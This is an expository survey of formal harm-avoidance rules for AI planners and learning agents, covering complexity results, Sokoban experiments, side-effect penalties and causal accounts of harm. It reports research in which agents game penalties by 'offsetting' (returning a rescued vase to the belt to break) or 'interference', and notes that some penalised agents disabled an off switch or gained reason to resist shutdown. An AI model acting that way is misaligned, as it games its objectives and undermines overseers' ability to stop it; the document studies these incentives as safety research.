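Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows as the input gets larger. They usually call a problem tractable if a program can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square.

Checking a plan against the 1994 rules is tractable. To test a finished plan against dont-disturb, a program runs the plan once and checks the protected condition in the starting state and after each step. For a plan with 22 actions, that means checking 23 states. Some responses to a threat are also quick to compute. According to Weld and Etzioni, refusing an action takes a fixed amount of time, and disavowing a threat takes time proportional to the size of the starting state.

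A plan with 22 actions has 2²² versions, or about four million, because the machine could keep or leave out each action. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking whether the do-no-harm principle permits a plan is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a program can verify quickly. For a forbidden plan, the proof is a harmful fact and a list of actions to leave out, since running the shortened plan shows that the harm is gone. A permitted plan has no such proof in general, because we'd have to rule out every shortened version. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists expect no such method exists.

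The Asimovian check is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The extra difficulty comes from the alternative plans, which may use any available action and be of any length. A task with *n* yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states, and the shortest plan that avoids a harm may pass through a large share of them, which makes it too long to serve as a short proof.

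The Asimovian check is in effect ordinary planning, repeated for each remaining harm with that harm's removal as the goal. The survey *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) lists planning as PSPACE-complete, a result from the 1990s.

Lindner and colleagues also show that any planning problem with a single goal fact can be turned into an Asimovian check. They treat the absence of the goal fact as a harm by giving it a negative value, then ask whether doing nothing is permissible. If the fact is false at the start, doing nothing is permissible exactly when no plan can make it true. One sentence in their proof reverses this condition, but they state it correctly later in the same paragraph.

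| Rule | Cost of checking a plan | What shows that a plan fails |
|---|---|---|
| No action bad in itself | polynomial time | a bad action |
| Dont-disturb | polynomial time | a step after which the condition is false |
| Do-no-harm | co-NP-complete | a list of actions to leave out |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | co-NP-complete | a list of effects to delete |
| Asimovian | PSPACE-complete | another course of action, perhaps a very long one |
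| Utilitarian | PSPACE-complete | a way to reach a better state |

A deadline makes the Asimovian check easier. If the machine has only a modest number of steps, any alternative that avoids the harm is short enough to write down and run, so the check falls into co-NP. *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (2023) uses similar reasoning for plans involving several agents. It argues that deciding whether some plan would lead an agent to expect a certain kind of responsibility should be NP-complete, because a program can guess a plan and then check it. (NP is the counterpart of co-NP, in which the "yes" answers have short proofs.)

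Checking for harm is similarly hard under causal definitions. According to *Quantifying Harm* (2022), deciding whether an event harmed someone is a problem in the complexity class DP, which is at least as hard as both NP and co-NP. A program has to find evidence of the harm and also show that no smaller set of causes would be enough.

### A logic puzzle as a treatment plan

To prove that the do-no-harm check is hard, Lindner and colleagues start from 3SAT, a standard hard problem about logical formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses, and each clause offers three conditions, at least one of which must hold. The question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause at once. For example:

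(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or not z)

This formula is true if one or two of the variables are true, but not if all three are or none is.

The proof turns the formula into a plan. With switches and lamps added to make it easier to picture, the patient's wound is open at the start, three switches are off, and the machine takes seven actions:

1. X, Y and Z each turn on one switch.
2. C₁ lights a lamp if at least one switch is on.
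3. C₂ lights another lamp if at least one switch is off.
4. G achieves the machine's goal, and also closes the wound if both lamps are lit.
5. B cuts the patient, so the wound is open at the end.

The plan fails the do-no-harm principle if leaving out some of these actions would leave the wound closed. A few of the 2⁷ = 128 versions show how this works:

| Actions left out | Switches on | Lamps lit | Wound after G | Wound at the end |
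|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | x, y, z | C₁ only | open | open |
| B | x, y, z | C₁ only | open | open |
| X | y, z | both | closed | open |
| X and B | y, z | both | closed | closed |
| X, Y, Z and B | none | C₂ only | open | open |

Only six of the 128 versions end with the wound closed. All six drop the cut, keep both lamps and the treatment, and turn on one or two switches. Their switch settings are the six ways to satisfy the formula. With three switches the answer is easy to see, but with hundreds of switches and clauses, finding which actions to leave out means solving 3SAT.

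Lindner and colleagues made a slip in writing this proof. The harm is that a variable *b* is false, and *b* starts out false. In their workshop paper and in the copy of the 2019 paper on their group's website, G and B both set *b* to false. As written, the harm is never removed, and the plan passes whether or not the formula has a solution. For the proof to work, G must set *b* to true. The official AAAI text words the proof the same way, but its plain-text version has lost the symbols for true and false, so it is unclear from that version whether the printed paper corrects the slip.

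With the correction, in the version that leaves out only X, the machine heals the patient and then cuts her, reopening the wound. The cut guarantees that the original plan ends in harm. Without it, if the formula happened to be true with every switch on, the patient would end up healthy and the plan would pass at once.

Under the full plan in the example, the machine turns on one switch too many, so the treatment does nothing and the patient stays wounded throughout. The do-no-harm principle still forbids the plan, because the machine could have healed her by doing less. The principle therefore forbids some failures to help, but only when some of the plan's actions would have healed the patient without the rest.

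The proof would also work without the cut. A program can quickly test whether the formula is true with every switch on. If it is, the formula has a solution and the question is settled. If it isn't, the plan without B still ends with an open wound, and deciding whether the machine could have avoided this by leaving out actions is as hard as before. The problem is therefore hard even when no wound is reopened, though reopening one is a convenient way to prove the result.

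### Which plans are hard to check

The shortened versions always include the plan that does nothing. If doing nothing would have avoided a harm, the original plan fails after a single comparison, as in the example of the unrepaired cut. The long search is needed only for harms that would have been there anyway.

In a world without outside events, those are the harms present at the start, which are exactly the ones Weld and Etzioni's formulas exempt. So the do-no-harm principle is harder to check than restore only where it might also be stricter.

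A program can check in one pass whether a machine heals a wound and then reopens it, which the informal wording of dont-disturb already rules out. The long search is for less obvious cases, in which the machine could have avoided a harm only by leaving out a particular combination of actions.

### A cat, a train and four million plans

Benninger's student project shows how much work it takes to check a plan in practice. He adapted Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. In his version, a cat may sit on a square, and the player kills it by walking or pushing a crate onto that square. Some squares are railway track, and a passing train crashes if a crate is on the track.

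He built his planner on Fast Downward, an existing planning program, and compared five variants with plain A*, a standard search method that keeps a list of unfinished plans and extends whichever looks most efficient overall. Four variants add a penalty for harm so the search tries harmless plans sooner. The fifth searches as usual and checks only finished plans. All five reject a finished plan that fails the do-no-harm principle.

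Each action cost one point. Plain A* found the cheapest solutions, which involved a train crash in problem 1 and a dead cat in the others. The cheapest permitted plans that the variants found were longer:

| Problem | Cost with plain A* | Cost of a permitted plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1: a crate that can block the track | 8 | 10 |
| 2: a cat, and a crash nobody can prevent | 7 | 9 |
| 3: a cat in the way, and a long detour | 5 | 22 |
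| 4: problem 3 with a crash nobody can prevent | 5 | 22 |

The search times, in seconds, varied far more. These are for runs in which the planner used a common method of estimating the remaining cost:

| Method | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain A* | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Count avoidable harms in every unfinished plan | 0.429 | 0.767 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
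| Same, but stop at the first avoidable harm | 0.015 | 0.679 | 0.254 | over 3,600 |
| Same count, but store the results of shortened plans | 5.217 | 0.312 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 |
| Penalise all harms, avoidable or not | 0.011 | 0.039 | 0.213 | 775 |
| Check finished plans only | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.629 | 809 |

Problems 3 and 4 both have 22-step solutions, but the fastest variant took about a fifth of a second on problem 3 and 13 minutes on problem 4. The solution to problem 3 ends with no harm, so it passes without any comparison. In problem 4 the train has crashed, and the planner must go through 4,194,304 shortened plans to make sure that the player couldn't have prevented the crash by leaving out steps. Each further step doubles the number of plans, so at the same rate a 32-step plan would take more than nine days.

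Bad plans were much quicker to check. On problem 4, the variant that checked only finished plans considered thousands of them before it found a permitted one. Most failed almost immediately because the planner compared them early on with doing nothing, which would have let the cat live.

Checking unfinished plans as well was usually not worth the extra computation. Even a search that never took a wrong turn would have to run 8,388,606 shortened plans to reach a 22-step solution this way. Penalising every harm took less computation and worked well here, even in problem 4, where it wrongly counted the unpreventable crash against the player. Almost every plan received the same penalty, so the ranking hardly changed.

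Benninger suggests merging shortened plans that lead to the same state. In the one-wound model this would remove nearly all the work, because only two states need tracking after each step, however long the plan is. It can't help in every case, since the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of variables. He also suggests that forbidding temporary harm would speed up the search.

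### One move, two descriptions

How a modeller writes an action can change the moral verdict as well as the running time. In the original Sokoban model, each move includes its start and end squares, as in "move right from square A to square B". If the planner leaves out one move, the player won't be on the square where the next move starts, so the planner has to skip that move too.

Benninger gives an example with two crates, one of them on the railway track. The player walks right twice, past the crate on the track, and pushes the other crate up onto the goal. The train then hits the crate that the player never touched. If the player had left out one of the steps to the right, pushing up would have moved that crate off the track and prevented the crash. But the push in the plan is specified for a different square, so it becomes impossible when a step is removed. The planner therefore doesn't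 detect that the crash was avoidable, and it permits the plan.

Benninger rewrote the actions so that "move right" and "push up" apply wherever the player is. The planner then rejected the three-step plan and found a five-step one, in which the player pushes the crate off the track and then onto the goal. Benninger treats this as the correct result, and it follows from the definition.

The result is still odd, because the player didn't put the crate on the track and the crash would have happened even if he had stood still. His plan fails only because a garbled version of it would have prevented the crash by accident, while standing still would have passed. The original model produces the verdict most people would expect from a rule against *doing* harm, but only because the later actions become impossible.

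Fast Downward also took 32.9 seconds to translate the rewritten model, compared with 0.07 seconds for the original, so Benninger ran his experiments on the original. The permitted plans in those experiments therefore passed a check that can miss some shortened versions of a plan.

The verdict on the reopened wound depends less on how the modeller writes the actions. The modeller might write the cut as "open a closed wound", which the machine can do only if the wound is closed. The plan would still fail, because the cut comes last, so leaving it out doesn't make any other action impossible.

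### A test that a standard planner can use

Krarup and colleagues do not need to search through shortened plans, because their simpler test checks only whether an action in the plan produced a harm that remains at the end. To find plans that pass, they add a marker to the model for each harmful fact. The marker starts false, becomes true when an action produces the harm, and becomes false again when an action removes it. The goal requires that, for each harm, either the harm or its marker is false at the end.

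For the reopened wound, the treatment clears the marker and then the cut sets it, so the plan misses the goal. The plans for the repaired cut and the untreated wound both meet the goal. Any planner that can handle the enlarged model can look for a permitted plan without a separate moral check. Planning is still hard in the worst case, but the planner doesn't have to run millions of shortened plans for each candidate.

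They were mainly interested in explaining verdicts to people. A user can ask why the robot chose one action rather than another, and the system looks for a plan containing the suggested action and compares it with the robot's plan. They recruited 300 people online through Prolific to test whether these explanations help, and excluded anyone who took less than 3 minutes or more than 30, which left 245.

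Each participant read the trolley problem and then a robot's judgment about pulling the lever, with a reason based on one of three principles. A utilitarian robot permitted pulling it because saving five lives is better than saving one. A deontological robot considered only whether an act is bad in itself, and permitted pulling the lever because that act isn't. A do-no-harm robot forbade it because pulling the lever would cause the one person's death. Three of the six versions also explained the robot's view of doing nothing. Participants then read the footbridge problem and rated how likely the robot was to reach each of four judgments.

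The predictions depended strongly on the principle (F(6, 944) = 33.5, p < 0.0001). Compared with the other two groups, people who had read the utilitarian explanation thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing and less likely to approve of holding back. Adding the robot's view of the alternative made no statistically significant difference.

The deontological group provides the best evidence that people inferred a principle. Their robot had permitted pulling the lever, yet they expected it to object to pushing the man. The other two groups could have predicted correctly by repeating the verdict they had just read. The footbridge dilemma can't show whether people distinguish a do-no-harm robot from a deontological one, since both forbid pushing and permit doing nothing. Each dilemma involves a single action, so the study doesn't test whether people would understand why a robot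 may ignore a wound but may not heal and reopen it.

The six group sizes also add up to 242, not 245. The figure of 944 in the main result fits 242 people giving four ratings each, if the analysis treated every rating as independent. One person's four ratings are related, so the results are probably less statistically significant than reported, although an effect this large would be hard to explain away.

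### Later planners

Grandi and colleagues compare whole histories, which list the facts true at every step, instead of only final states. In their example, a robot delivering blood in a hospital finds someone in its path. It can ask the person to move and then wait, or it can sound an air horn, which is dangerous near an operating theatre. Because a history includes the intermediate states, a modeller could write a value against reopening a wound without comparing the plan with any shortened version.

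Someone still has to write the values down, and *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses a language model to help. The user supplies a planning task and some broad principles, such as privacy or beneficence, and the model drafts specific rules for the task. For example, a self-driving car might be justified in taking an unauthorised shortcut for an urgent medical case but not for a leisure trip. The user edits the rules and rates the importance of their good and bad features from 1 to 5. The language model turns the rules into code, another program converts the code into action costs, and Fast Downward plans with those costs. The user then sees the result beside a plan made without the ethical rules.

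In an earlier evaluation with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the method generated code successfully 82.2% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but users still have to review the planning code. Zhong and colleagues admit that the intended users are unlikely to have the technical knowledge to do this.

Action costs take little computation to use, but they don't forbid anything. If cutting a patient had a high cost, a planner with an empty goal would avoid reopening her wound, because it could meet the goal without the cut. If the goal required the cut, the planner would still make it.

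## Side-effect penalties and the vase put back on the belt, 2018 to 2025

A planner that follows a do-no-harm rule starts with a list of harmful facts. A reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, usually has only a reward for its task. If it earns more for crossing a room quickly and a vase stands on the shortest path, it learns to knock the vase over. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but would then have to think of everything else in the room that the agent could break.

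Krakovna and colleagues looked for a general penalty that needs no such list. At each step the agent receives

r − β · d

where r is the reward for the task, d is the distance between the current state and a baseline state, and β is a weight set by the designer. They prefer a penalty to an outright ban because some tasks require permanent changes. An agent that must never do anything irreversible can't make an omelette. With a suitable weight, the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs, but the small gain from a shortcut doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking a vase.

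This distance measures any change, good or bad, so the penalty can be as large for a rescue as for an accident. With one natural choice of baseline, the penalty can even reward the agent for undoing its own good work, such as reopening a wound it has healed, which the 1994 formulas merely permit.

### Three baselines and a plate of sushi

The planning rules also use the *starting-state baseline* and the *inaction baseline*, under which the agent does nothing throughout. The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which Krakovna and colleagues credit to Turner and colleagues, is how the world would be if the agent had acted as it did until the last step and then done nothing.

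The starting-state baseline works well when only the agent changes anything. To show what happens when other things change too, Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated sushi restaurant, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state, so the agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish away, which the researchers call *interference*.

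The inaction baseline removes that incentive, since the customer would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had done nothing. But it creates a different problem when the object on the belt is worth saving.

### The rescued vase

In a second simulation, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking it off, and an episode lasts 20 steps. Suppose an untouched vase breaks at step 4, the weight β is 2, and the distance is 1 whenever the vase is whole in one world and broken in the other. The agent can take the vase off at step 1 and either leave it off or put it back at step 2, in which case it breaks at step 5.

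| What the agent does | Reward | Steps with a penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | none | 0 |
| Takes the vase off and leaves it | 50 | 17 (steps 4 to 20) | 50 − 34 = 16 |
| Takes the vase off and puts it back | 50 | 1 (step 4) | 50 − 2 = 48 |

The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so every step with an intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent does best by collecting the reward and then letting the vase break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

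Changing the weight β doesn't help. If β is 0.1, leaving the rescued vase off the belt earns 48.3 and putting it back earns 49.9. If β is 3, leaving it off earns −1, which is worse than never rescuing it, while putting it back still earns 47. By the same arithmetic, a robot rewarded for treating an open wound would treat it, collect the reward and then reopen it.

In Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, an agent with no penalty almost always left the vase safe. It scored 0.98, where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the undesired one, so the penalty caused the problem it was supposed to prevent.

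### How to measure the distance

The experiments tested each baseline with three ways of measuring distance from it. One of these, *unreachability*, is how hard it would be for the agent to get from the current state to the baseline state. It reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible change, so the penalty for breaking a hundred vases is no larger than the penalty for breaking one.

*Relative reachability* looks at every possible state s and averages how much harder each has become to reach:

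d = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and R(x; s) is 1 if the agent is already in s, 0 if it can't get there from x, and in between if getting there takes time. With a discount of 0.99 a step, for example, R is about 0.98 for a state two steps away. *Attainable utility* replaces the states with a set of arbitrary reward functions and measures how much the agent's best possible score on each would change.

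A third simulation tested sensitivity to the size of a side effect. A box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it is stuck for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it somewhere it can still be moved. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes in each of the three simulations. Krakovna and colleagues repeated this with 20 sets of random numbers and reported results for whichever of eight penalty weights, from 0.1 to 300, worked best.

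| Distance measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | traps the box | traps the box; puts the vase back if discounted | traps the box |
| Relative reachability | takes the sushi | puts the vase back, except in one variant | no fault |
| Attainable utility | takes the sushi | puts the vase back, in one variant only sometimes | no fault |

The agent with the unreachability penalty avoided taking the sushi only by accident. It couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't influence the agent's choices.

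The successful variant of relative reachability in the inaction column counts only losses of reachability and ignores how long it takes to get from one state to another. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so it carries no penalty under this measure, and the agent gains nothing by putting the vase back. But the measure also gives no penalty for a harm that the agent could still repair. In the one-wound model with both *treat* and *cut* available, the agent can get from either state to the other, so the penalty is zero for every plan, including one that cuts a healthy patient and leaves her bleeding. The robot in Susan Calvin's falling-weight example uses a similar loophole.

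In a separate test with the inaction baseline, agents under relative reachability or attainable utility disabled an off switch if the penalty counted only losses, but not if it counted every change. Krakovna and colleagues note, however, that counting every change also discourages improvements.

### One step at a time

The stepwise baseline stops the agent from offsetting because it penalizes each change only once, when the agent makes it. But it misses delayed harm unless the agent looks ahead. When the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, so a direct comparison with the baseline shows no damage. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing at that step, so the baseline already includes the broken vase.

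To catch delayed harm, the agent compares two *inaction rollouts*, which are predictions of what would happen if it did nothing from then on. One starts after its latest action, and the other starts from the world in which it skipped that action. Taking the vase off the belt changes the prediction from a broken vase to an intact one, so the agent loses 2 points in the earlier example. If it then leaves the vase off, it loses nothing more and ends with 48. If it puts the vase back, the prediction changes again and it loses another 2, ending with 46. The agent therefore leaves the vase off the belt.

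The agent may also leave its own damage uncorrected. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the stepwise penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door behind it doesn't remove the penalty. If reaching the store is worth 10 points and the penalty for changing the predicted future is 2, the agent scores 8 by leaving the door open. Closing it saves the vase but changes the predicted future again, so under a measure that counts every change the agent scores only 6.

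Cutting a patient and then treating her gives the same result. The plan changes her predicted future twice, so it incurs a larger penalty than cutting her and leaving her untreated. A measure that counts only losses penalizes the two plans equally, so the agent still has no reason to treat her. The full inaction baseline does better with both the door and the wound because it compares each step with a world in which the agent did nothing.

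A stepwise baseline also assumes that stopping is safe. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a driver on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. A driving agent would therefore receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Paying for the vase to stay safe

The agent should undo the effects of opening the door, because that is only a means of getting to the store, but it should not undo the rescue of the vase, because that is the purpose of taking it off the belt. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed going back to the full inaction baseline, which allows both kinds of offsetting, and changing the task reward so that the agent no longer gains from bad offsetting.

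The agent would earn a reward at every step while the vase is off the belt, instead of a single reward for moving it. With 5 points a step and the earlier penalty of 2, leaving the vase off for all 20 steps earns 100 − 34 = 66. Putting it back at step 2 earns 5 − 2 = 3. The designer has to specify only what the task should achieve, which seems fairer than having to list everything the agent must not disturb.

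The same paper replaces the penalty with a bonus for keeping future tasks possible, such as putting flowers in the vase. The agent gets the bonus only for tasks that would also have been possible if it had done nothing, so it gains nothing by taking the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in worlds without chance events the agent has no incentive to interfere, meaning that when there is no task reward, no course of action earns more of the bonus than doing nothing. Exact versions of the method avoided both interference and side effects in every small world where they could run. A neural-network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode in the hardest world. None of these experiments tested offsetting, so they provide no evidence that the change to the reward works.

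*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), which Krakovna posted under her online name, adds another option for tasks with occasional rewards: the inaction baseline could reset each time the agent earns one. Once the agent has collected its reward for saving the vase, doing nothing would leave the vase safe, so putting it back on the belt would count as a deviation from the baseline. Weld and Etzioni's reference point moves similarly with each new command.

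### Still unsolved in 2021

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, David Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) raise three objections to the change to the reward. (David Lindner is not the Felix Lindner whose group proposed the do-no-harm principle.)

The first is that the finished task may have bad effects of its own. Suppose taking the vase away jams the belt and spoils the food behind it. A reward large enough to stop the agent from putting the vase back might also be large enough to make it ignore the food. The second is that many tasks have no end point. An agent running a chemical plant, for instance, earns its reward continuously as the plant produces. The third is that an agent that earns points for as long as the vase is safe has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

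They conclude that offsetting is "still an unsolved problem" and call for a baseline that prevents bad offsetting and allows good offsetting. They suggest drawing a causal graph, which links each event to its direct effects. The agent would have to leave alone anything the graph shows as a direct effect of reaching the goal, such as the vase surviving, but could undo anything else it had changed, such as the open door. This works only if someone has the graph and the task has a definite goal. In the reopened-wound plan the goal is blank, so the healed wound can't count as an effect of reaching it and isn't protected.

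David Lindner and colleagues also object to rollouts in which the agent stops acting after one step. An agent that jumps has to plan its landing, but in the rollout it does nothing once it is in the air. Similarly, a surgeon in the rollout would make an incision and then do nothing. The researchers suggest predicting what the agent would actually do next.

### Penalties that stop agents from helping

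Later work has not produced an agreed solution. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest a compromise in which the agent compares its next several steps with doing nothing for the same period. The agent would then have a reason to close the door behind it, but not to reverse something it did long ago. They worry about reversing old changes because people may have made decisions that depend on them. For example, a patient whose wound closed last year has probably gone back to work. The compromise would still allow the original fault, however, because the agent puts the vase back on the belt one step after rescuing it. Naiff and Goel accept that risk because they think bad offsetting over a short period may not do much damage.

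Many later researchers kept the stepwise baseline. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) used it in a simulation based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashes a vat to save a drowning child. The agent earns a point for reaching a goal and loses a little for each step. In some versions a person is trapped in a vat, and the agent can free them only by smashing it.

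With the vat on the shortest path and no side-effect penalty, the agent freed the person in 98.7% of episodes, but only because smashing the vat was a shortcut. With the penalty, the rate fell to 0.3%. The penalty counted only losses, so the agent was penalized for smashing the vat and got no credit for freeing the person. Tong and colleagues then added a reward for improving the other person's situation, which the agent estimated from its own experience of being stuck in vats. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%, and the agent still avoided smashing vats in versions without a trapped person.

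A stepwise penalty is always zero when an agent does nothing, so an agent penalized too heavily stops acting. *RLVP* (2026) reports that training with a penalty and no reward for the outcome reduced task success to zero in every run. In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), even mild penalties almost completely stopped agents from finding the exit in one task, and didn't make them any safer. The usual advice is to start with a heavy weight and lower it until the agent does its job, but David Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent may go straight from useless to harmful. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the weight while the agent operates, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur, but it doesn't settle which baseline to use.

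These penalties are also hard to use outside small simulations. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) points out that existing measures require observing the state of the world, which an advanced agent in an open environment can't do completely. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents when evaluating a model rather than when training it.

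### The planning rules as baselines

The baselines are easier to compare with the planning rules if the distance counts only harm. Suppose an agent in the one-wound model loses 1 point whenever the wound is open but would be closed under the baseline. For the stepwise baseline, we compare the two rollouts after each action.

| Test plan | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
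| Untreated wound | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unrepaired cut | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repaired cut | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reopened wound | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unpreventable wound | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Preventable wound | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The starting-state column has the same verdicts as the formula for dont-disturb. If the penalty applies only to the final state, the repaired cut incurs no penalty and the column matches restore. The stepwise column matches Weld and Etzioni's informal wording of dont-disturb, so their wording and their formula correspond to different baselines. None of the planning rules matches the inaction column.

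None of these baselines matches the Asimovian principle, which also forbids failing to prevent harm. Like the do-no-harm principle, the penalties cover only the first clause of Asimov's law, which forbids causing harm. In the comments on Vika's post, a reader asked whether an impact measure should judge the baseline itself, since what happens by default is sometimes terrible. Vika replied that the baseline shows what would happen by default, not what ought to happen, and that a death that would have occurred without the agent is not part of its impact.

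Checking a plan takes much less computation with the stepwise baseline than with the do-no-harm principle. The baseline uses only versions of the plan in which the machine stops early, so a plan with 22 actions has 23 versions to check, counting the full plan, instead of about four million. The two methods give different results for only one of the six plans, the repaired cut. David Lindner and colleagues' suggestion about rollouts would remove that difference. If the agent compares its finished plan with each version that stops early, the repaired cut passes and the reopened wound still fails. This comparison would not catch a plan that fails to heal a patient only because the machine turned on one switch too many, since stopping early wouldn't have healed her either.

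### Whether the do-no-harm principle solves offsetting

If "the vase is broken" is a harmful fact, the do-no-harm principle gives the right answers for both the belt and the door. An agent that puts the vase back on the belt violates the principle, because the vase would be safe if the agent had left out that step. An agent that opens the door and leaves it open also violates it, because the vase would not have broken if the agent had stayed at home. An agent that closes the door in time complies. The principle blocks the bad offsetting and requires the good, which is what David Lindner and colleagues asked of a new baseline. But it also forbids the robot to collect the heater it lent for the evening, which most people would want it to do.

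The principle's success with the vase depends on the modeller labelling a broken vase as harmful. If the principle treated every fact as harmful, a plan would fail whenever leaving out some of its actions changed the final state, so the machine could do nothing with a lasting effect. Labels aren't enough without the right comparison. An agent that uses the inaction baseline and is penalized only for harm earns 50 points whether it leaves the vase off the belt or puts it back, so it no longer has an incentive to let the vase break, but it has no incentive to keep it safe either.

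Krakovna and colleagues had set out to avoid writing such labels by hand, so a planner that has them starts with an easier problem. Learning agents probably can't do without them altogether. David Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant that is penalized for the total mass of its waste. It may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen, and changing the size of the penalty doesn't fix this. Stuart Armstrong made a similar point in reply to Krakovna's post: a pedestrian's death is bad, but a pigeon flying off the road is fine. She answered that the agent would lose more options by hitting the pedestrian, so a good distance measure could distinguish the two. But *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that such measures protect the agent's own options, and the pedestrian's death matters even if the agent loses no options.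 Klassen and colleagues had already defined side effects in planning by what other agents could still do in a 2022 paper. Later in the discussion of her post, Krakovna agreed that impact measures probably can't entirely avoid needing information about which effects matter, although an agent might learn some of it by observing how people have arranged the world.

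## Causal and counterfactual definitions of harm, 2022 to 2026

People who write planning rules and side-effect penalties mostly argue about the baseline and leave the modeller to define "harm". Philosophers who have tried to define harm also disagree about the baseline. One of them, Ben Bradley, called harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it with better-behaved concepts. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern quote him in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), but they tried to make the concept precise, as did Richens, Beard and Thompson in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). Both groups used causal models, which are sets of equations that determine each variable's value from the values of its causes. With such a model, we can change one action and work out what would have happened.

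### Three accounts of harm

On the simplest account, someone is harmed if she ends up worse off than before. Hanser's version, as Richens and colleagues describe it, counts any loss of a basic good, such as health, as harm. Restore and the formula for dont-disturb are planning rules of this kind. Richens and colleagues object that the account can't distinguish a death caused by a doctor from one caused by a disease. The same weakness makes both formulas reject plans in which someone suffers a wound that could not have been prevented.

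"Before" is also ambiguous in the case of the reopened wound. The 1994 formulas use the machine's arrival as the baseline, but Hanser's account would count the cut as a harm because the patient had gained health and then lost it.

On the second account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. Philosophers call this the counterfactual comparative account, and Richens and colleagues describe it as the most widely accepted. The do-no-harm principle applies it to every combination of a plan's actions. The Asimovian principle widens the comparison to anything else the machine could have done.

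On the third account, to harm someone is to cause her to be in a bad state. Harman's version lists pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability and death. The closest planning rule is Krarup and colleagues' test for an action that produced a harm that remains. Richens and colleagues point out that a thief who takes half of a lottery winner's jackpot harms the winner, although having half a jackpot is hardly a bad state. They also object that the account leaves "cause" unexplained, and that explaining it reintroduces the comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

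### Harm measured against a default action

Richens and colleagues start from the second account and make the comparison explicit. The modeller chooses a default action ā, and the harm done by action a in circumstances x, with outcome y, is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

Here U measures how good things are for the person affected. The sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default action might have had, each weighted by its probability given what actually happened. An outcome counts only if it would have been better for her than the actual one. If nothing depends on chance, the harm is the amount by which she would have been better off under the default, or zero if she wouldn't have been.

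Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 80% survive, but they say doctors systematically prefer the first treatment.

Compared with no treatment, the first treatment harms nobody, while the second harms 10% of patients, because half of the people it kills would have recovered without it. The second also saves 40% of patients from death, against 30% for the first. Benefit minus harm is therefore 30 percentage points for both, which is the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the change in expected utility, so an agent that maximises expected utility has no reason to prefer either treatment. To make the agent prefer the first, they subtract a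 penalty, λ·h, from its utility, where h is the harm and λ is the agent's aversion to harm. In their model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a lower dose reduced the expected harm by 90% and the benefit by only 2%.

The formula also gives the right result for partial relief, unlike the do-no-harm principle. If a treatment turns a severe wound into a mild one, the harm under the formula is zero, because the patient would have been worse off under the default of no treatment.

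### Harm as a shortfall that somebody caused

Beckers and colleagues use a default *utility*, d, instead of a default action. It is the level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An action X = x that leads to outcome o harms someone if there are an alternative action x′ and an outcome o′ such that:

- **H1:** u(o) < d, so she is below the default.
- **H2:** X = x rather than X = x′ causes o rather than o′, and u(o) < u(o′), so the action caused this outcome in place of a better one.

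The harm is "strict" under a further condition:

- **H3:** u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is what would really have happened under x′.

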